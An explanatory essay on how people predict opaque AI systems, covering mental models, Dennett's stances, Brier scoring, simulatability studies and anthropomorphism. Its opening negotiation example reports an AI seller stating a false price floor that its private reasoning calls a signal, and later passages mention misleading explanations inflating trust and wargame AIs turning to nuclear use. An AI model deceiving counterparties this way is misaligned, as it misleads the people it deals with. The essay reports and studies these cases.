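# How people predict the behaviour and intentions of AI systems they do not control

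## What it takes to predict an AI from the outside

Predicting an AI system from the outside means forecasting what it will do without being able to read its code, see its instructions or set its goals. Chess players have done this for decades with computer opponents, and pilots do something close to it with autopilots. Such prediction is becoming part of ordinary commerce. PYMNTS's *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor* (2026) describes a Japanese retailer whose voice agent guided 30,000 shoppers through appliance purchases in two weeks. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts. A person's *counterpart* is an AI system that the person deals with but does not control, whether it acts as opponent, negotiator or partner. The counterpart is *opaque* if the person cannot inspect its goals and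 internal workings.

### A buyer and an AI seller

In one experiment in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained AI seller negotiated with three buyers over a baby product listed at $34.99. One buyer offered $18, and the seller replied that it could not accept less than $34.99. The buyer then offered $32.50, and the deal closed below the list price.

The buyers in this experiment were also AI systems, but a human buyer would likewise have seen only the seller's messages and priced offers. The seller also generated private reasoning before each message, where it described the $34.99 demand as a way "to signal seriousness", in the hope of one more increase from the buyer.

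The narrowest thing a buyer could try to predict is the seller's next move, such as the price of its next counteroffer. It is more useful to predict how the seller would respond to a change, such as an offer of $32.50 or the buyer walking away. The most ambitious prediction is about the seller's goal. A seller whose goal is the highest price behaves differently over a whole afternoon from one whose goal is to clear stock, so a correct guess about the goal would support many predictions at once. It is also the hardest guess to check. A seller with a true floor of $34.99 would have sent exactly the same message as this bluffing seller. A buyer who took the message as a fact about the seller's limit would have predicted a refusal at $32.50 and paid $2.49 too much.

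A correct forecast of an AI's behaviour may not be enough to predict the outcome, because whoever deploys the AI can override it. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, reported that a car dealer revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a vehicle because the offer was too good. A customer could have predicted the chatbot's offer without foreseeing that the dealer would revoke it.

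The company that runs an AI seller can read its instructions, replay one negotiation a hundred times, change a single line and see what happens, and switch the system off if the results are bad. Some of this control also makes prediction less necessary, because a company that sets the seller's goal doesn't have to infer it. The buyer gets only one conversation, and the seller might accept any offer the buyer makes to test it. The buyer can still walk away, which is much harder for a pilot in flight or a government facing another state's military software.

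### Mental models

Without access to the system, the buyer has to predict its behaviour from a *mental model*, an internal picture of how the system works. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that all thought works this way, with the mind carrying a "small-scale model" of reality and trying out alternatives on it before acting. In his account, a person translates an outside event into symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can judge a bridge design this way without building the bridge and sending a train across it.

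A model does not have to look like the thing it represents. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations in the way that tides do. Craik also warned that a model is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from its object, and this applies to every case below.

In practice, people's mental models are rough. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman describes watching experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They confused the features of one calculator with those of another. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that didn't need clearing, and some called their habits superstitions. The extra presses took almost no effort and worked on every machine, so the users had little reason to find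 out which ones were necessary, and a mental model can stay wrong for years when its errors do so little harm.

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) also explains where these models come from. Users never see the designer's conception of a system. They build their own model from what Norman called the system image, which includes the displays, the manual, the error messages and everything else they encounter. Norman advised designers to make that image clear and consistent so that the user's model would match the designer's. This advice assumes that the designer wants the user to understand the system, but an AI seller's operator may not. The seller's statement "I cannot accept less than $34.99" was part of the system image, and it supported a false model of the seller.

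### Three stances towards one chess program

A forecaster also has to choose what kind of model to use. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) sets out the options with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. Suppose the player leaves a pawn undefended as a trap. If the program takes the pawn, it will lose its queen six moves later.

A forecaster who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a machine will do from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. In principle, the forecaster could trace the electrical activity through a chess computer to work out its next move. Dennett thought this would be a "pointless and herculean labor" for a working machine, and reserved the stance mostly for breakdowns. For example, a player can use it to predict that an unplugged machine will not take the pawn.

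A forecaster who takes the *design stance* predicts what a program will do from how it is built, assuming that it runs as designed. Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead and picks the line that wins the most material. If taking a pawn would lose the queen more than four moves later, the search won't reach that loss, so the forecaster predicts that the program will take the pawn.

A forecaster who takes the *intentional stance* treats the program as an agent that acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. The program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules and the position, so the forecaster expects it to make the best move and leave the pawn alone. That prediction fails here because the program searches only four moves deep, which makes it less rational than the forecaster assumed. The same prediction would be right for a program that searched much deeper, and the forecaster could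 make it without knowing anything about the search.

Dennett defended the intentional stance on practical grounds. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, and a human opponent did better by working out the most rational move and expecting the program to play it. Dennett acknowledged that this method fails if the forecaster is mistaken about the program's goals or information, if no single move is clearly best, or if the forecaster is not good enough at chess to find the best move. People who play strong programs today are usually not good enough to find it, so they can predict that they will lose but usually not which moves will beat them.

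Dennett observed that when a prediction based on an agent's beliefs and goals fails, people first revise their view of what the agent knew or wanted, and only later question whether it is rational. This is sensible with human acquaintances, but with an unfamiliar machine, a forecaster can explain almost any action after the fact by assigning the machine some goal, and so learns nothing.

Predicting the program this way does not require deciding whether it has a mind. Dennett argues that a player will predict the same move whether they speak of the computer's beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal settings. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) likewise argue that learning which inputs tend to produce which outputs improves predictions of present-day AI in wargames, whether or not there is "a mind at home". But predictions do depend on which traits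 people assume when they call a program an "agent". Dennett assumed only rationality, perception and action. People often also assume traits such as moods or loyalty, and this habit, called anthropomorphism, can make their predictions less accurate.

### What a language model's behaviour depends on

The rules of chess fix a chess program's goal, but many newer AI systems are *large language models* (LLMs), which have no such fixed goal. An LLM is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to estimate what comes next. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this description is accurate but a poor guide to behaviour, because so much depends on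 what developers and operators do around this core process.

To predict a model's behaviour, an outsider first needs to know how it was trained. After the initial training on text, developers use example answers and human ratings to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that hold what it has learned. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that, in its official app, refuses or gives party-line answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of this censorship comes from the weights and some from filters in the app. Because the company published the weights, outside groups were able to retrain or edit them to produce variants that answer such questions and keep most of the original's abilities. Someone who knows only that an AI system runs on R1 therefore cannot tell whether it will answer them. When a model's weights are private, an outsider cannot even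 tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter.

Predicting an AI also takes some knowledge of its instructions. An operator usually gives the model standing instructions in a system prompt, which the person on the other side does not normally see. League and Dawson had AI players run two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis. The states avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations, so the result is only suggestive, but it shows how one hidden sentence could matter more than anything visible in the counterpart's earlier conduct.

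Predictions also depend on the model's version. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and several models in a price negotiation where the seller's minimum was $225,000. The human negotiators settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-nano reached $228,500, while GPT-4.1-mini drifted to $225,000 whichever side it played. Newer models have long overtaken these small ones, and there is little reason to expect the exact figures to carry over. But because GPT-4.1-mini drifted to the seller's minimum even when it was the seller, a forecaster who had watched it before would have beaten one who took the intentional stance and reasoned about what a rational seller wants. League and Dawson complain that vendors also update their models, sometimes in the middle of a study.

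Researchers have begun to separate these influences. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment that distinguishes the effects of model capability, provider and prompt wording. It treats how the gains were divided as behaviour under one common set of prompts, not as a bias built into the model.

Finally, replies depend partly on chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the operator's settings determine how the software chooses among them. Replies vary little if the software always picks the most probable token, but if it samples more freely, the same message can get a concession on one occasion and a refusal on the next. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution of possible replies that the model has learned from the single reply that a user sees. A sensible forecast about such a system states how probable a given reply is.

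### Why predictions fail

A prediction can fail because the observer has seen too little of the system, because their model of it is wrong, or because the system's behaviour is partly random. These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) distinguish uncertainty that more observation could remove from uncertainty that it could not. A person can understand a die perfectly and still be unable to predict the next roll. In one of their studies, participants saw the output of a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. The examples included no blue triangles, so nobody had much basis for predicting where one would go. A few more examples would have removed that uncertainty. Blue circles went sometimes to A and sometimes to B, so watching more of them would give a better estimate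 of the odds but would never make the next one certain.

A wrong idea of how a system works causes a different kind of problem. Another system from the same research labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the individual words. It labelled both "Wasn't good..." and "Average food at best" as positive. Someone who assumes that the system reads as people do will mispredict such cases, and can keep doing so after many examples unless they notice what the errors have in common. League and Dawson make a similar point about running one AI model over and over. If the model is biased, many runs can give a very precise wrong answer.

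The buyer who expected a refusal at $32.50 could have been wrong for any of three reasons. The buyer might never have seen how this seller treats offers just below the list price, the buyer might have mistaken a bluff for a limit, or the seller might have refused the same offer on another run. A single outcome is not enough to tell which, and the buyer, unlike the operator, cannot replay the negotiation to find out. Hidden causes also look like chance to the buyer. The seller in the experiment returned to this buyer because the other two had stalled at lower prices, but none of that appeared in the messages this buyer received.

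People do not reliably notice when a system has become harder to predict. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 participants 20 of the review system's decisions and then asked them to predict its response to new sentences. For some participants, the researchers had added random noise to the word scores. Those participants predicted significantly less accurately than the others but felt just as able to predict the system. People who saw the important words highlighted felt better able to predict than people who saw the same information as bar charts, but their accuracy did not detectably differ. Across all participants, feeling able to predict the system had almost no correlation (0.05) with predicting it accurately.

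People who felt more able to predict the system did do moderately better in a more flexible analysis that also accounted for trust, time spent and other factors. The system was also far simpler than an LLM, and only 25 people saw each noisy version. The researchers suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review sounded positive, which made the system seem more familiar than it was. An AI that writes fluent English gives people at least as much to rely on. So the question about any explanation, statement of intent or record of past moves is whether it makes forecasters more accurate or only more confident.

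## How to score a forecast apart from the confidence behind it

A buyer who says that an AI seller "will probably come down a bit" has made a forecast that almost nothing could prove wrong. A forecast can be scored if it specifies an event, a deadline and a probability, as in "There is a 70% chance that the seller will accept $32.50 within its next three messages." The event should be specific enough that two people reading the transcript would agree on whether it happened. The deadline stops the forecaster from waiting indefinitely to be proved right, and the probability records how confident the forecaster was.

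The forecaster also has to write all this down before the seller replies, because it is easy to find a goal that explains a reply once it is known. Scientists have a similar problem. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) argues that causal explanations are always incomplete, and recommends preregistration, which means recording predictions and plans before collecting data, to expose what researchers only think they understand.

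A forecaster can test whether a piece of information helps by answering the same questions before and after receiving it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design with a question-answering model. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's new answer. The predictor then reads an explanation of the original answer and predicts again. Human forecasters might improve just by trying again, so a fair test also needs a group that predicts twice without the explanation. If a buyer reads the seller's stated policy and moves from 60% to 90% on every forecast without getting more of them right, the policy has only made the buyer more confident.

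### The Brier score

The *Brier score* measures accuracy and confidence together. For each forecast, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to the event, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

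Suppose two people each make ten yes/no forecasts about the seller, and each gets six right. One is 90% sure every time. Each correct forecast adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. The other is 60% sure every time and scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24. Someone who knew nothing about the seller and said 50% every time would score 0.25. Higher scores are worse, so the 90% forecaster did worse than the person who knew nothing, despite getting most forecasts right.

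If a forecaster always states the same confidence *c* and is right in a fraction *h* of cases, the Brier score equals *h*(1 − *h*) + (*c* − *h*)². The first term depends only on accuracy and is 0.24 for both forecasters. The second term is the penalty for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.09 for the 90% forecaster and zero for the 60% forecaster. The match between stated confidence and accuracy is called *calibration*. Overconfidence and underconfidence both make the score worse, because the penalty is zero only when *c* equals *h*.

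Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If a seller accepts six of ten offers, a buyer who says 60% before each one is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which offers the seller will accept. A buyer who says 90% before the six accepted offers and 10% before the other four has a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.01, compared with 0.24 for the first buyer.

Ten forecasts are also a short record. With five right instead of six, the 60% forecaster would have scored 0.26, worse than a constant 50% forecast. Gross overconfidence shows up in fewer forecasts, because someone whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1% of the time.

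### Simple rules to beat

A constant forecast of 50% is the easiest rule to beat. If a seller accepts 80% of all offers, a buyer who forecasts 80% every time will score 0.16. A buyer who studies the seller closely and scores 0.20 has beaten the constant 50% forecast, but would have done better to forecast 80% every time. Another simple rule is to predict that the model will do what it did last time. This would have worked well on GPT-4.1-mini, the model that drifted to the seller's minimum price whichever side it played.

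When a system performs a task that has right answers, the baseline for a forecast is to predict that the system will answer correctly. Someone who can do the task will predict about 90% of a 90% accurate classifier's outputs this way, even if they know nothing about the classifier. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) removed this advantage by balancing their test between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong.

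Even with that precaution, what a forecaster brings to the test can still affect the score. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs in place of human forecasters. On several datasets, the LLMs predicted more than 70% of a classifier's outputs from only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour. Half the test cases were classifier errors, so a forecaster who always gave the right answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the LLMs must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations then added little for most of the LLMs. Without the test that left out explanations, a researcher could easily have credited them with the whole 70%.

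### New inputs and changed inputs

Researchers use two kinds of prediction test, both described in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In *forward simulation*, a person predicts a system's output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, as now usually run, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a stated change to the input. A system's *simulatability* is how accurately people can make either kind of prediction.

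The restaurant-review classifier that Schuff and colleagues built can illustrate both forward simulation and counterfactual questions. In forward simulation, someone watches the classifier label other reviews, then predicts its label for "I expected it to be better". The classifier labels that review positive. A counterfactual question would be whether the classifier's negative label for "I do not like it!" changes if the reviewer writes "don't" instead of "do not". It changes to positive, because the classifier handles contractions badly. Someone who thinks the classifier labels reviews by their meaning will expect no change, so this one question exposes a specific error in their mental model.

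A buyer mostly needs counterfactual predictions, such as what the seller will do if the offer rises by two dollars. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a test even closer to the buyer's problem, asking people what they would have to change to get a desired output. For a buyer, the answer might be the lowest offer that closes the deal. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the effect of ready-made changes, because that is easier to do on a large scale. The baseline to beat in their version is always predicting that nothing will change, which does well if most of the changes are too small to affect the output.

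Test designers also have to decide what to do when the information implies no prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a model that said a monkey would not outlive a human, on the grounds that people live about 80 years. A reader cannot infer from this how the model would answer a question about the animals' weight. The paper's precision measure leaves such questions out, so an explanation can score well on precision while covering very few cases. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input. This is closer to a negotiator's situation, because a negotiator has to act in the hard cases too and can admit ignorance by saying 50%.

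Outside the laboratory, people can score only some of their counterfactual forecasts. A buyer who offers $32.50 never learns what the seller would have done with an offer of $25. The buyer can still write down a probability for each offer they are considering, then score the one for the offer they make. This record covers only offers the buyer was willing to make, so it may not show how the seller responds to very low ones.

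### Feeling able to predict

Schuff and colleagues measured people's sense that they could predict a system, which they call *perceived predictability*, separately from their accuracy. Their questionnaire has six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. Two statements concern prediction in general, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Two ask whether the person has seen enough of the system, and two ask about the reasons and patterns behind its decisions. The researchers narrowed 60 candidate statements down to these six through expert reviews, interviews and a trial on the fictional shape sorter. In that trial, people rated a highly consistent sorter about two points higher than a very erratic one, so they could notice unpredictability when they had no opinion of their own about the right answer.

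The researchers divided their 200 participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups saw a noise-free version of the review classifier, accompanied by highlighted words, bar charts or no explanation, and three of these groups could also type in their own sentences and see the result. The other two groups saw versions with medium or high noise and no explanation. Everyone studied 20 labelled reviews, predicted the classifier's labels for 20 more, and then filled in the questionnaire. The classifier got half the reviews in each set wrong, so a person who judged only the mood of each test sentence would have predicted only half the labels correctly.

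| What varied | Perceived predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words instead of bar charts | Higher | No detectable difference |
| Noise added to the word scores | No detectable difference | Lower |
| Higher trust in the system | Higher | Lower |

The drop in accuracy was not the participants' fault, because nobody could have predicted the noisy versions as well as the clean one. But their confidence did not fall with it, even though the examples included repeated sentences to help them spot inconsistent labels. Being able to experiment did not detectably improve accuracy either, and about a fifth of the people who could experiment never did.

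The result for trust is an association, since nobody assigned people to trust the system. It may also partly reflect the design of the test. A person who trusts a classifier expects it to label reviews correctly, but this one mislabelled half the test sentences. The same person might have predicted very well if the classifier had nearly always been right.

Trust may also explain why perceived predictability was linked to accuracy in the more flexible analysis but not in the simple correlation. People who felt able to predict the classifier also tended to trust it (the correlation was 0.56), and trust went with lower accuracy, so trust could hide the link in the raw figures. The flexible analysis compared people with similar levels of trust and allowed for curved relationships, so the link could show. The link is not robust, because the researchers found no significant effect when they reversed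 the analysis and tried to predict the feeling from accuracy. A buyer who asks only how well they feel they can predict a seller is relying on the simple correlation, which showed no link to accuracy.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Schuff and colleagues suggest that people failed to notice the noise because of the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. Leon Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain.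 People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

The usual account of this effect is that people can rate their understanding from a general sense of familiarity, but a written explanation has to say how each step causes the next, which makes a missing step hard to overlook. People also confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

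A buyer who claims to understand an AI seller could try the same exercise. Does the seller compare each offer with a fixed minimum, with the list price or with what other buyers have offered? What makes it lower its price, and by how much? Does it matter how many offers the buyer has already made? Trying to answer these questions would show the buyer any gaps in their understanding and give them specific claims to test where they do have answers.

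But explaining how something works may lower people's confidence without showing them where they are wrong. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their understanding of six devices before and after explaining one of them. In their second experiment, ratings of the explained device fell from 3.47 to 3.11 out of 7, and ratings of the other five fell at least as much, from 3.47 to 3.03. People who had only copied out a description of a bedroom also lowered their ratings, from 3.56 to 3.37. Part of the drop therefore comes from being asked twice, and part seems to be a general loss of confidence that extends to things people never tried to explain. This could make an overconfident buyer better calibrated, but it would not help the buyer predict which offers the seller will accept.

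### Why trust ratings are no substitute

Developers often evaluate explanations by asking users whether they trust the system or find it helpful, which is easier than testing users' predictions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared such ratings with performance. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether the fat content was above a certain level. The explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

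In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's decisions about the fat content of meals. They trusted the AI slightly more when it explained its decisions by showing similar meals, and 62% preferred that version, but they predicted 64% of its decisions correctly with either kind of explanation. They also knew the true fat content of each meal. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, anyone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have beaten the average participant by 11 percentage points.

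In another experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. This time they trusted the AI that listed ingredients more, and 63% preferred it. But when its advice was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 63% when the AI showed photographs of similar meals. An operator can also manipulate trust through misleading explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much after seeing misleading explanations as after seeing truthful ones that revealed the bias.

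The meal experiments also suggest that prediction tests can mislead. The two kinds of explanation did equally well when people predicted the AI's decisions, but one was clearly better at helping people catch its errors. Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort, since people who have to predict an AI must study its explanations, while people busy with a decision of their own can skip them. A buyer working out what to offer next is similarly busy, so forecasts made during real negotiations are a better guide to the buyer's skill than forecasts made in a quiet exercise beforehand.

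## What people assume about a machine before they have seen it act

Before a negotiation starts, a buyer has not seen the AI seller act, so they must base their first prediction on an assumption about what the seller is like. People usually draw that assumption from what they know best, which is other people. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people do this.

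### Three causes of anthropomorphism

According to the theory, people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to explain or predict something, and when they want company.

People can nearly always draw on what they know about humans, because they have a lifetime's experience of being human. Small cues lead them to apply this knowledge to objects. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes and a voice as examples, and an AI seller that writes "I cannot accept less" gives a similar cue.

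Psychologists call the wish to explain and predict *effectance motivation*. It is strongest when people face something they can't control. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes an experiment with marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did so more often. In other experiments, participants played games for money with an unknown partner. When they lost or got an unfair share, they were more likely to conclude that the partner was an intentional agent and not a mindless computer. A buyer may likewise see more intention behind a bad offer from an AI seller than behind a good one.

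The wish for company probably matters less to a buyer than to someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening. The other two factors apply to almost anyone who bargains with an AI.

### Unpredictable machines

If people anthropomorphise in order to predict, an erratic machine should seem more human than a regular one. Waytz and colleagues tested this in 2010. In their survey, people whose computers malfunctioned more often attributed more of a mind to them. But thinking of a computer as moody could also make someone remember more of its failures. Three experiments addressed this problem by comparing predictable gadgets and robots with unpredictable ones. In all three, people attributed more mental states to the unpredictable machines. The researchers also found that unpredictable machines prompted more activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds.

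In another experiment, participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid some of them to predict what it would do. The paid group rated the robot as more humanlike than the others did, which suggests that trying to predict a machine's behaviour can make it seem more human.

It is unclear whether thinking of a machine in human terms improves people's predictions about it. Waytz and colleagues showed people short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, and asked them to describe two of these in human terms and two objectively. People felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had described in human terms, but the researchers did not check whether they were. Waytz also leaves open whether a player who anthropomorphises a chess computer is more likely to beat it.

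*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* suggests that people may anthropomorphise things because they are unpredictable, and that those things may then seem more predictable. People could therefore still feel able to predict a system as it becomes more erratic. Participants in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues felt just as able to predict a noisy classifier as a clean one, which would fit this explanation, although that experiment was not about anthropomorphism.

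Seeing intentions can also bias a forecast. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people feel that its trends were more likely to continue. Similarly, a buyer who thinks a seller is "softening" may expect another concession for that reason alone.

### Social habits and labels

Researchers disagree about whether people have to believe a machine has a mind before they treat it as a person. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that they don't, because cues such as language and turn-taking trigger social habits automatically. In one experiment from this line of research, people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people are kinder about a colleague to the colleague's face, but afterwards they denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

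Jim Blascovich, a psychologist who studied characters in virtual reality, proposed that a character's social influence depends on how far people believe there is a mind behind it and on how realistically it behaves. In his view, a character that people take for a program has to behave more realistically to influence them as a person would. If he is right, remembering that the seller is only software should help the buyer stop reacting to it socially, but if Nass and Moon are right, it will not do much.

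Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested how much a label alone changes people's judgements of a machine. They gave 145 people short accounts of accidents at work. In one, a metal rod pierced the shoulder of a worker who was repairing a conveyor belt. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was. The accounts were otherwise identical. On a seven-point scale, people rated robots 0.27 points higher than machines on agency, which covers capacities such as self-control, and 0.29 points higher on blame. A second experiment with 143 people found differences of 0.30 and 0.35. It found no difference in the feelings people attributed to robots and machines, which were close to zero for both.

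These shifts are small, and a full description had a larger effect. Another 282 people read about a military robot with either basic or sophisticated sensing, navigation and independence. On average, they rated the basic robot's agency at 3.15 and the sophisticated one's at 4.24, and they blamed the sophisticated one more for a civilian's death. But readers learned what the robot could do from that description, while they learned very little from the labels. Dawtry and Callan point out that the "robot" and the "machine" in a matched pair of stories could have been the same device.

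This gives some support to both accounts of social behaviour. The difference in how much agency people attributed statistically explained about half of the extra blame, as Blascovich's account would suggest. But people also blamed robots that they rated as having almost no feelings and that therefore could not feel remorse, which looks more like habit.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which the companion framing affected what mental capacities people attributed to LLMs. An operator who calls a system an "agent" rather than a "pricing tool" may therefore partly determine what the buyer first assumes about it.

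### How people generalise from one answer

Once people have seen an AI do something, they have to judge what else it might do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use for this the *human generalization function*. It takes a question, an LLM's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's belief about whether the LLM will get the second question right.

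To measure this function, the researchers asked people how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, the pattern was regular enough for a small language model to predict much of it. The model predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted that wrong answers would change minds more often than right ones.

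These habits work well for people, but they can fail for an LLM. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question that gave figures for income, spending and saving. People who saw this became more confident that it could work out the following sum:

((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The first bracket comes to 3 and the second to −6, so the answer is −3. The model got it wrong.

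An example with invented numbers shows why it seemed reasonable to expect a model that gets a hard question right to get an easy one right too. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a model is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong model gets 80% of hard questions and 98% of easy ones right, and a weak model gets 20% and 70%. Before seeing any answers, the forecaster gives the model an 84% chance on an easy question, the average of 98% and 70%. A right answer to a hard question is four times as likely to come from a strong model, so it raises the probability that the model is strong from 50% to 80%. The forecast for the easy question becomes 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 92%. If the model then gets the easy question wrong, the updated forecast has a worse Brier score than the original (0.85 compared with 0.71), even though the evidence behind the update was accurate.

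The calculation is correct, but it relies on a single scale of ability covering both questions. A student who can do the economics can almost certainly do the sum, but a language model may have learned to answer textbook economics questions without becoming reliable at arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can do worse in practice because people overestimate what else it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics and get wrong answers in single-variable calculus, while a user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

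One study compared eight LLMs with the beliefs that people would probably form about them. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when trusting a wrong answer was no worse than rejecting a right one. When trusting a wrong answer was much worse, GPT-4 came last, though the gap between it and the best model was small (0.379 against 0.392). A small language model standing in for people generated the beliefs.

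### Human difficulty and AI difficulty

A single wrong sum could be bad luck. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked for a general pattern. They propose that people judge how difficult a task is for an AI partly by how difficult it is for humans:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux use the term *human projection* for the habit of judging how hard a problem will be for an AI by how hard it is for humans. The number λ represents the strength of this habit, from 0 for someone who ignores human difficulty to 1 for someone who relies on it completely. People who project should expect an AI to do worse on problems that humans find hard. Surprising results should also change their expectations more, so a success on a hard problem should raise them a lot and a failure on an easy one should lower them a lot.

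Researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured how often people got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, and it failed about as often on the problems people found easy as on the ones they found hard. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict its answers. The average prediction was 80%, close to its actual score, but predictions ranged from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. People therefore expected too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

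Forecasting 82% every time would have avoided this error. On the hardest problems, a forecast of 65% instead of 82% adds about 0.03 to the expected Brier score, a small penalty. Learning also followed the predicted pattern. The researchers estimate that a success on one of the hardest problems raised forecasts about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest, while the corresponding difference for failures was only about 5 points.

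Human projection can do more harm when people have to decide where to use an AI. In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. For half the participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw a "black box" described without human references.

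At the end, 34% of the people who saw the humanlike version chose the AI for every problem, and 55% chose the best policy. Of those who saw the black box, 15% chose the AI for every problem, and 73% chose the best policy. The groups were small, but this experiment measured whether people made good choices, whereas the puppy and alarm clock experiment measured only how well people felt they could understand and predict. It also suggests that a buyer can benefit from thinking of the seller as a device, at least when there are many results to learn from.

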